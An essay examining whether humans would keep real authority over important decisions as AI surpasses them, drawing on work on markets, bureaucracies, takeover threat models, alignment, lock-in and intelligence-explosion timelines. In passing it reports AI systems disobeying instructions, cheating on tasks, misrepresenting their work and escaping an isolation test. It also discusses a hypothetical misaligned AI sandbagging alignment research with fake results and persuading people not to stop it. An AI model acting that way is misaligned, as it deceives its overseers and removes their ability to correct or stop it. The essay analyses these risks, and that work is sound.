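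Runciman thinks modern states and corporations are more like machines than ancient Rome was, because they are easy to copy. Denmark and South Korea, for example, became rich using the same basic design of state, though they have little else in common. As modern states and corporations spread, economies grew much faster and life expectancy more than doubled, a transformation Runciman calls "the First Singularity".

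It may seem odd to treat an organisation as a decision-maker when people cast all the votes and sign all the papers. But a group's procedure can produce a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose the law lets a commission close a hospital only if the hospital is unsafe and its patients could get treatment elsewhere. Three commissioners disagree:

| | Is it unsafe? | Could patients go elsewhere? | Should it close? |
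|---|---|---|---|
| First commissioner | yes | yes | yes |
| Second commissioner | yes | no | no |
| Third commissioner | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the commission votes on each condition and then applies the law, it will close the hospital, although two of the three commissioners think it should stay open. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. No commissioner is lying or confused, but the result depends on the procedure as much as on anyone's opinion.

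But the procedure has this power only while the commissioners go along with it. The two who oppose the closure could agree to vote on the final question instead, or resign and tell the newspapers why. Runciman concedes that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up, but he thinks AI might change that.

A reviewer in the New Statesman accused Runciman of political quietism and of detachment about war, inequality and climate breakdown. The criticism is partly fair. Runciman writes that if the world ends, "it won't really be us who did it", because states and corporations will have done it. But an executive who approves an oil field is still making a choice, even if the board would replace anyone who refused.

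### A singularity that ended in 1918

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar claim in a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*. He argued that the singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It brought unpredictable technological growth, a disorienting change in how people lived, and a closer union of people and machines. It also created markets and bureaucracies, which he described as vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exercising control. He considered them "ceaselessly calculating" but not intelligent, and he avoided saying that they had purposes.

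Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion". His singularity also fails two parts of Wood's definition, since it took far longer than a decade and involved no machine more intelligent than people. But it raises the possibility that people can lose control to something that isn't intelligent.

He later developed the idea with three colleagues in *Science*. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large AI models to markets, bureaucracies and democracies. All of these turn an enormous amount of information into a summary that people can act on, and lose some of it in the process. If frost ruins the coffee harvest in Brazil, the price rises and the world drinks less coffee, without anyone deciding how much less. A café in Oslo buys fewer beans even if its owner never hears about the frost.

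Summaries can leave out important information. Farrell and colleagues write that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building.

The choice of summary also affects who gains. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), Farrell and Shalizi describe how merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could buy a farmer's grain at a lower grade's price, mix it with just enough better grain to reach a higher grade, and sell the whole lot at the higher price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against rules that looked purely technical. The grading system took some control over prices away from farmers, and the elevator owners profited.

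Some parts of the comparison between AI models and markets have held up better than others. In March 2025 Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger wouldn't change this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, which makes AI harder to compare to a library catalogue. However, the account of markets and bureaucracies could still be right even if it describes AI poorly. In the 2026 essay Farrell and Shalizi say that the singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of it. They had previously treated it as finished.

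### Nobody in charge, or a few people?

In Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency*, Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, said that humans are not in charge of important decisions now and "rarely or never have been throughout human history". He thought AI was less likely to take control by itself than to be controlled by existing power structures from the start.

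Ben Waber, who ran a company that analyses behaviour at work, told the same researchers that humans would continue to control these systems, meaning "the humans with power within those organizations". He and Lunenfeld may well be describing the same world but disagree about whether a board of directors counts as humans or as a power structure. Lunenfeld is close to the truth if "humans" means most people, since most people who have ever lived had no say in wars, borders or laws. But if it means some people, he is wrong about many cases, including the elevator owners.

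Even powerful people have limited options. Technology determines which options exist, so no ruler in 1800 could decide to vaccinate a country against polio. Failures to coordinate remove other options, as they did for the two insurers that might both have preferred to keep their human reviewers. Hierarchy limits people further, because subordinates choose among the options their superiors leave them, and superiors know only what subordinates report.

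From far enough away, history can therefore look as if nobody steered it. Jan Kulveit, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that this view denies human agency altogether. He accepts that humanity is not very coordinated now but thinks it could become more so. Governments have sometimes coordinated already, as in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each country's industry would have gained by continuing to use them while others stopped.

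### The power to refuse

The best reply to Runciman and Shalizi is that states, companies and markets have always needed people, who can strike, disobey, vote or revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that tax collection relies on widespread voluntary compliance. They also argue that needing educated workers and motivated soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

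The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a useful test because nobody was controlling the American stock market for a few minutes. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold them in one block, passed the job to a broker or managed the sale personally. Instead, the trader chose a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. The program did this "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' joint report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

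The program sold an average of 3,750 contracts a minute for about 20 minutes. Its rule contained a feedback loop. High-frequency trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. If volume rose this way from 40,000 to 80,000 contracts a minute, the program would raise its sales from 3,600 to 7,200 a minute. Prices collapsed, though no person or program had chosen that result.

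People soon took back control. A safeguard that the Chicago exchange had installed in advance stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices. *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (CNNMoney, 2010) noted that the joint report made no specific recommendations for preventing another crash. But regulators had already introduced automatic pauses for individual shares, and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission said the findings reaffirmed the importance of the steps taken since the crash (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

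The trading programs couldn't block any of this, because a trade is worth something only if exchanges, banks and courts honour it. Humans therefore kept control of the rules even while they lost control of prices for some minutes. This fits the dependence reply well, but it is an easy case because people could undo much of the damage by cancelling trades.

Farrell and Shalizi mention a much harder case. In Maoist China, each official had a reason to report a good harvest, so provincial statistics were exaggerated. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Suppose a village grew 100 tonnes of grain, officials reported 200, and the state took 30 per cent of the reported amount. The village would have 40 tonnes left instead of 70.

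The Chinese state depended on its peasants for food, but this did not save them from the famine of the Great Leap Forward. People still controlled the system, however. Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, after Peng criticised the policy to him in 1959, and the leadership changed course in the early 1960s. Dependence on people may limit how long a state can ignore them, but a great many can die before it reaches that limit.

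Needing workers in general also doesn't give much power to any particular worker. Runciman's own example is the migrants who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. The organisers needed labourers, but they could replace any who complained. Refusal works when people refuse together, or when they have skills that are hard to replace.

### When machines no longer need people

AI could remove this dependence. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone. The term means a population of AI systems that, together with the robots, power stations, mines and chip factories that support it, could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. No state, company or market has ever come close to being able to continue without people.

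Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Lee stresses how hard it is to make robots that have hands as good as a person's and don't constantly need repair. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge isn't written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI systems on that knowledge.

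They agree that machines might take over the decisions well before they can do without people. Lee imagines a society in which an AI model makes all the high-level decisions and tells people what to do through earpieces, while cameras show it what they see. He thinks this could be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He guesses it would need at least tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. They would no longer make the high-level decisions, but they could still bring the system down by taking out their earpieces.

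Conversely, a fully self-sufficient set of machines might obey a few owners perfectly, as in Wood's economic singularity. Everyone else would then lose the power to refuse, because the owners would no longer need anyone's work.

Organisations can also come to depend on AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system, and still find this very hard because it has no workable alternative. As in a strike, the outcome of a dispute over the system depends partly on who can hold out longer. If a hospital can't treat patients without its AI system, and the system's owner would lose only a week's fees, the hospital will probably give in first.

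The claim that humans made the important decisions before the singularity is therefore true only in a weak sense. Humanity as a whole has rarely decided anything, and most people have had little say over the decisions that shaped their lives. But institutions needed people to carry out every important decision, and when enough of those people acted together, they could often block it or replace whoever had made it. For that power, the important divide is the point at which institutions stop needing people, which could come years before or after machines start making the decisions.

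The divide would also be hard to see. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots do much of the physical work, and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining workers are. People might have to go on strike to find out how much power they still had.

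## Could people keep the important decisions?

People who had lost the power to strike could still make the important decisions if the machines deferred to them. They could also limit what machines can do, reserve some decisions for themselves by law, stay in charge as owners, or enhance themselves enough to keep up. Under any of these arrangements, machines could surpass people at nearly all intellectual work without taking control.

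### Machines that defer

Good's condition is that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. To meet this condition, the machine has to do more than obey people. It has to report its own faults, including ones that would lead people to shut it down. It has to let people overrule it even when it concludes, perhaps correctly, that they are making a mistake. If it designs its successors, it has to pass these traits on to them.

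Keeping each new generation of machines deferential to people is hard because small risks accumulate. Suppose that superintelligence takes 49 generations of machines, as in the example of 10 per cent gains. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of producing a successor that also defers to people, the chance that all 49 do so is about 61 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it is about 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that nobody notices and repairs a failure, so the actual chance depends heavily on whether people can still inspect the systems.

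The evidence in late 2026 was discouraging. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent generations are harder to oversee. Nobody yet knows how to reliably use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is more hopeful. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he suggests that the least intelligent AI able to solve the alignment problem might be no smarter than the best human researchers, since a company could run millions of copies for the equivalent of centuries. If such an AI arrives before any that could defeat humanity, it could make the later ones safe. A misaligned AI might deliberately do this research badly. Alexander replies that it would also want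 its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good alignment research in secret while giving people fake results. He thinks people could plausibly catch it.

Alexander defines the "point of no return" as the point after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate people. He would put the chance at 50 per cent if companies worked on safety only as much as normal business incentives encouraged. He admits that he doesn't understand the technical work well, and says that most of the smartest alignment researchers are much more pessimistic.

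If alignment succeeds, people may pass the point of no return and go on making decisions only because the machines let them. Their authority could still be real. The army could overthrow most elected governments, but a government whose generals reliably obey it still decides whether to go to war. People would be in a similar position as long as they understood what they were deciding. They are more likely to lose real authority as the minister did, by no longer checking a system that is nearly always right.

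### Limiting what machines can do

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without any technical breakthrough. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, but think people can choose how much power each system gets.

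Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods from engineering and computer security to having a person approve every decision. These include audits, automatic shut-offs, reversible actions, and giving each system only the access it needs. They expect that people asked to approve everything would stop checking properly, or that organisations requiring such approval would lose out to less careful competitors. The ministry could let its system read patient records but not issue orders. It could close wards one at a time, keep them ready to reopen, and halt the programme automatically if ambulance journeys became too long. The minister would examine few individual recommendations but would still control the limits on the system.

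They give two reasons to expect organisations to accept such limits. First, poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense, and a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Second, where the market fails, regulation can end a race to the bottom, as it has in industries from steamboats to meatpacking. They cite the recent example of Cruise, which deployed its self-driving cars more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results, lost its licence and fell behind.

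Regulation of this kind could solve the problem of the two insurers, but it works best when the harm is easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where the cause of harm is very hard to show. Harm from a gradual loss of human authority would probably also be harder to trace than harm from a car crash.

They also expect institutions to have time to learn, because adopting a technology takes decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan pointed out that factories took 40 years to reorganise around electricity. Alexander doubts that institutions will have that long. His median estimate is that ten years will pass between the first AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them. But he expects AI that is obviously smarter than the top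 human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields only four years after that first AI. On that timeline, institutions would still be learning to supervise one kind of system when a far more capable kind arrived.

Slow adoption would hold back the more capable systems too. Even Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years between that first AI and the point of no return, because reaching it would probably take widespread use as well as superhuman ability. The main disagreement is over whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Companies now need specialists to install new software and train staff, but Alexander expects AI to do that work. He also thinks a superhumanly persuasive AI could convince people not to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, external limits will be much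 weaker, because AI could persuade the people who operate them.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without aligning it didn't "even seem particularly hard". Ten months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that was supposed to isolate them, which is the kind of external limit the two recommend, although people regained control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their analysis leaves out military AI, where the pressure to remove limits may be strongest.

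Even if the limits hold, the people in charge might choose to hand over their decisions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that Narayanan himself seemed to describe a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Those executives would keep only formal authority.

In the keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI systems run companies and hire and fire people "already dystopian", whether or not the systems are aligned. He compares knowledge workers of the future to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. But unlike a crane, an AI system can also recommend what its operator should do. Narayanan also warns that people who use AI for tasks they haven't mastered will lose what skill they have. He spends about ten hours a week learning new subjects and ways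 of working with AI, and an overloaded minister might struggle to find that time.

### Decisions reserved by law

Governments have started to declare that people should make certain decisions. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This may be the most serious decision anyone could make, but the statement is a political commitment, with no inspections or penalties to enforce it.

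A president could fully honour a rule that a human must decide and still have only formal authority. If a warning system reported incoming missiles and recommended a response, the president might have a few minutes to decide and no other information. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The rule wouldn't give a president independent reasons like his to doubt the system.

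Talks on autonomous weapons have produced even less. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states supported a treaty to limit weapons that can choose and attack targets without direct human control. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) explains that the conference works by consensus, so a few states could block the proposal. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the final mandate used "develop" instead.

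Government experts have two years to draft an agreement on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Those states could write their own treaty, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997, but it wouldn't bind countries that didn't join.

Nine days after the Geneva talks ended, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, made a non-binding appeal to other governments to accept a much broader principle, that AI should always remain under human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had made another non-binding appeal to his own industry, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He thought avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to change course, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent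 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices already discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. These rules hold a particular person responsible for the result, which gives that person a reason to check the chatbot's advice. But if courts decided that a doctor who ignored a more accurate system was negligent, liability would give doctors a strong reason to do whatever the system recommended.

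A law could protect real authority more directly by requiring the conditions it depends on. For example, it might delay every hospital closure by 90 days and make the ministry employ enough analysts to assess closures without the system. This would cost money every year, and a government might be tempted to cut the analysts once they had agreed with the system a few hundred times.

### Owning the machines

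People might also hope to stay in charge as owners. Machines would do the work, and people would live on the profits and tell the machines what to do.

The English landowners whom Kulveit and colleagues use as a warning had similar advantages at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital, which was mainly land, and they dominated politics. But much of the new wealth came from factories, canals and railways, and a lot of it went to the people who built them. Landowners could have sold their estates and invested in industry, but they would have had to guess which ventures would succeed. Index funds make this easier today, though they miss most new companies until they are large. If AI creates new industries, today's owners could become much richer even as their share of the economy shrinks.

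Even a small, repeated loss of wealth to AI systems would matter eventually. Suppose that in each round of economic growth, people permanently lose 1 per cent of their share of all wealth to AI systems. They would own less than half of everything after 69 rounds, or after seven if they lost 10 per cent each time. At 1 per cent, this would take over 1,700 years if a round lasted 25 years, but if a round lasted one year, it would take 69 years, which is within many people's lifetimes.

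One weakness of this argument is that machines can't legally own property today, so wealth that today's owners lose will go to other people unless governments change the law. Machines could more easily gain control of companies that people still legally own. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers, and someone with a small stake in thousands of companies can't follow what each one does. If AI systems ran the companies, shareholders could still vote to replace them, but they would have to realise that something was wrong and find a better manager, probably by asking another AI system.

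Alexander is more optimistic. He thinks that if many AI companies, suppliers, employees and pension savers had a stake in AI, they might prefer to keep the existing economic and political system and share the gains instead of fighting for control. Democratic governments could then tax the wealth and support people who owned nothing. This is a good reason to think most people could be rich, but a weaker reason to think they would direct the machines, because people can live comfortably on dividends from companies they don't control.

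### Deciding with an enhanced brain

Kurzweil expects people to keep up with machines by merging with them. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument that doesn't depend on implants. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI's help, because using tools is part of what makes human intelligence special. Narayanan calls his goal "co-superintelligence", in which people working with AI stay ahead of AI working alone.

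One could test whether an enhanced person was really deciding by varying the person and the software separately. Suppose two finance ministers with different priorities had the same implant, and each produced a budget before and after a software update. If their budgets differed and the update changed little, the ministers' own priorities would be determining the result. If their budgets were nearly the same and the update changed both in the same way, much of the authority would belong to the software or the company behind it. An implant could do 99 per cent of the reasoning and leave the minister in charge, much as a calculator does, while one that did only 5 per cent could take over the decision if that 5 per cent determined which options the minister considered.

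It would be harder to tell whether the implant had changed what its user wanted. A minister who cared less about hospitals after a year with an implant might have learned something important or acquired the company's priorities, and might not know which.

Merging with machines also helps only while the human part contributes something. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to the program's speed and think few real-world tasks are similar. If many turn out to be like chess, the biological part of an enhanced person would mostly slow down the rest, and competitors would have a reason to do without it.

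### A few people in command

In Wood's economic singularity, a few people would control the machines and most people would lose their say in decisions. The decision claim doesn't cover this possibility because it distinguishes only between humans and machines.

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one. Someone with secret access to the best systems could use them to target key officials with persuasion. A government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or consolidate power.

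Alexander finds it hard to imagine a company's chief executive doing this. The executive would need help from people on the alignment team and from security staff who watch for unauthorised changes to the AI's values. Alexander compares it to a hospital executive getting doctors to kill political enemies through deliberate medical errors. Such conspiracies are rare because so many people must take part. He finds a government coup scarier, although he thinks the American public would have many chances to discover and prevent one.

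His argument about companies weakens as companies automate. At Anthropic, AI already writes most of the code and does much of the monitoring. If AI systems also took over the alignment and security work, a conspiracy might need only a few people. The systems could refuse to take part, but only if their developers had trained them to do so and nobody had secretly changed that training.

A machine that obeys every order from its owner would help that owner carry out a coup. A machine that refuses illegal orders is safer, but it has to judge which orders are illegal, which gives it some authority over the people it serves. Courts could settle disputed cases if there was time and the machine accepted their rulings.

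Precautions against machines can also conflict with precautions against powerful people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that defending against superintelligence would mean concentrating power and controlling AI centrally. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, and their preferred defence is to spread power out, which often means making powerful AI more widely available. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Christiano fears, spreading it widely could be disastrous.

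Alexander thinks a successful coup would probably turn out fine in most cases, because a completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be cruel. He may be right about how well people would live, but if he is wrong, they would have no way to replace the dictator.

The dictator might not keep real authority for long either. Human ministers, generals and spies limit a ruler's power, but they also give the ruler separate reports to compare. A dictator who replaced them all with machines would depend on the machines to report what was happening and whether they had carried out his orders.

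## Can decisions made before it shape what comes after?

If machines will make the important decisions after the singularity, the last decisions people make before it matter a great deal, because they determine which machines take over and what those machines try to do. But Vinge also described the world beyond the singularity as unknowable, which, taken literally, conflicts with this idea. A government choosing between two ways of training its most powerful AI system would have no reason to prefer either if it could know nothing about the results. People can use their last decisions well only if they can predict something about what follows and the effects last.

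### Vinge's opaque wall

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their stories of superhuman minds millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable much sooner. He had faced this problem himself when he tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

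Vinge supported the idea with an analogy. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, in which each change is tested in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would make the future as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This is a good reason to expect faster change, but it doesn't show that people couldn't understand the result, even if they couldn't follow the changes as they happened.

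In *Event Horizon Thesis*, steven0461 sets out a more direct argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would have to be a superintelligence too. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody less intelligent can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its goals. The proof doesn't rule out predictions that are vague or only usually right, and governments rely on such predictions whenever they set a budget.

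Vinge argued that people are free to set the initial conditions of the singularity. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and even the largest avalanche starts with something small. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear. The comparison isn't very encouraging, because someone who sets off an avalanche can choose where it starts but has hardly any control over where the snow goes.

### What a lesser mind can know about a greater one

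The economist Robin Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking about the subject. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen of them commented and Vinge replied. A two-week debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

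Vinge compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hal Finney argued that even insects can predict some of what people do. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, some of which are people trying to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have long thrived alongside people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds, and suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection could be an example.

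Predictions based on selection don't require any insight into the machines' minds. Suppose two kinds of machine start out equally common, and one increases its numbers by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5. After a century, the first kind will be about 105 times as common as the second. Economics supports similar predictions, for example that machines competing for limited energy will tend to use it efficiently.

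But a prediction of this kind doesn't give people any influence. They could live well after the singularity without affecting the decisions machines make. Reasoning from selection may even suggest that early choices matter less, because machines that spread faster could replace the ones people had carefully designed.

In his replies, Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. He had no decisive argument against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. He had also come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a human one, but would have extraordinarily good intuition because the rest of the mind would be sorting through vast amounts of information. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that chief executives already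 make decisions in roughly this way. People might then be able to understand what such a mind wanted but not how it reached its conclusions.

Vinge also accepted that superhuman minds might not rule over people. The physicist Michael Nielsen had compared the relationship to the one between humans and bacteria, which humans have not managed to dominate. Vinge thought humans and superhumans could plausibly coexist, perhaps because the most powerful minds would prefer to live somewhere like the surface of a neutron star, but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind.

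Hanson's *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) then turned to timing. Hanson wrote that most people would accept that their descendants a billion years from now might be very hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that a change of that size could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed, and that computers had become far faster over the previous century without speeding up progress much.

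If the transition takes a week rather than decades, people won't have time to correct early mistakes and must get everything right in advance. Vinge thought a very sudden transition was most likely, but he hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer. He wrote that if it was slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like was "a matter of life and death". Hanson eventually gave up trying to establish exactly what Vinge meant, and concluded that he seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did.

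### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how someone can confidently predict an outcome without knowing any of the steps that lead to it. He imagines Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same next move for both. He still expects Kasparov to win, and this prediction has real content because it could turn out to be wrong.

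*Vingean uncertainty* shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and its opponent, having no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5 per cent chance. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The opponent has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. The opponent has probably missed something if Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, whereas a bizarre move from RandomBlue probably means the game will end sooner.

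To predict the winner, Yudkowsky has to know what Kasparov is trying to do. The rules of chess set the goal, but outside chess someone has to find it out. Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive if his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

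A superintelligence could presumably plan and learn what it needed to know about its surroundings, but it would be much harder to establish what it wanted. If people knew its goals, the chess argument would let them predict a great deal about the future, and the decisions that gave the machine those goals would be the most useful ones to study. Otherwise, they could predict only that the machine would probably achieve its goals, whatever they were. *Vingean uncertainty* adds that people could still draw some conclusions. For example, someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its builders wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for or whether the builders were friendly.

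Even when a system's goal is known, its methods may not be, and in government, unlike in chess, those methods affect bystanders. If a minister tells a very capable system to shorten hospital waiting lists, the lists will probably get shorter. It might do this by training more surgeons or by making it harder for patients to join a list, and the chess argument gives no way to tell which. The minister needs to predict the system's methods as well as the result, or to describe the goal so completely that every way of reaching it is acceptable.

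The stronger player might not always win, because some outcomes can't be predicted far in advance. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as the disks. No amount of intelligence can overcome this from a single measurement. But a player can keep watching the ball and use the flippers, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast. Chaos therefore limits a machine's ability to plan in advance more than its ability to react as it goes along. It also limits people who try to set a distant outcome with one early choice.

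### Why an early choice might last

A machine that corrects its course could also protect an early choice long after the people who made that choice had died. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper on Forethought's website, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values, and institutions that competently pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. This would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once established.

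Past rulers failed to make their decisions last indefinitely because they died, their successors wanted different things, their subjects rebelled, or foreigners invaded. AI systems wouldn't have to age, and an institution could copy them exactly instead of training successors who might disagree. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, rebellion would be much harder. A worldwide government would have no foreign rivals to invade it.

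Computers can also preserve information far more reliably than people can. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, independently of the others. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. If a computer kept three copies and corrected them by majority vote once a year, the bit would last about 3,400 years, and with 11 copies it would last more than two billion years.

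Preserving a text doesn't preserve its meaning, and American judges still disagree about constitutional amendments ratified in 1791. Finnveden and colleagues answer that an institution could also preserve minds that understood the original values and consult those minds about new cases. This would work only if the minds were faithful to those values from the start, and ensuring that is the alignment problem. If developers got alignment wrong, the institution might preserve values nobody had chosen.

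The paper's main claim is that this kind of lock-in would be possible, not that it is likely. It would require one institution, or an alliance of institutions, to become powerful enough to defeat every challenger. But a decision to build machines that killed everyone would be permanent even without any of this technology, because no one would be left to reverse it.

### Decisions with a deadline

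In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would face several hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, including who may use new weapons, what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress within a decade, with some of these decisions arriving before an aligned superintelligence could help. They reject the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that only alignment matters because people will lose everything if it fails and machines can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

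To show what that pace would mean, they imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the participants had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

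Faster technology wouldn't make people think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

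Some decisions, such as an agreement to share power, may be possible only before the singularity. Suppose two rival countries each have an even chance of winning the race to superintelligence. Each values total control at 100, an equal share at 80 and defeat at zero. Before the race, each expects an average of 50 from competing, so both would prefer to share. Once one has won, it would lose 20 by sharing and has no reason to agree. Even with an earlier agreement, it could be very hard to bind a winner strong enough to ignore it.

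MacAskill and Moorhouse list six kinds of preparation that could start now, none of which is to slow AI down. Governments could spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and remove rules that needlessly hinder officials from using advanced AI. People could try to ensure that the politicians and executives with the most power over AI are competent and accountable. They could also build AI tools for collective decisions, start designing laws for digital beings and space, and help others understand what may be coming.

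Chan and colleagues include slowing down as an option. They warn that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close", because progress would outpace normal policymaking. They want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. AI could also speed up threats more than defences. For example, it might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver vaccines.

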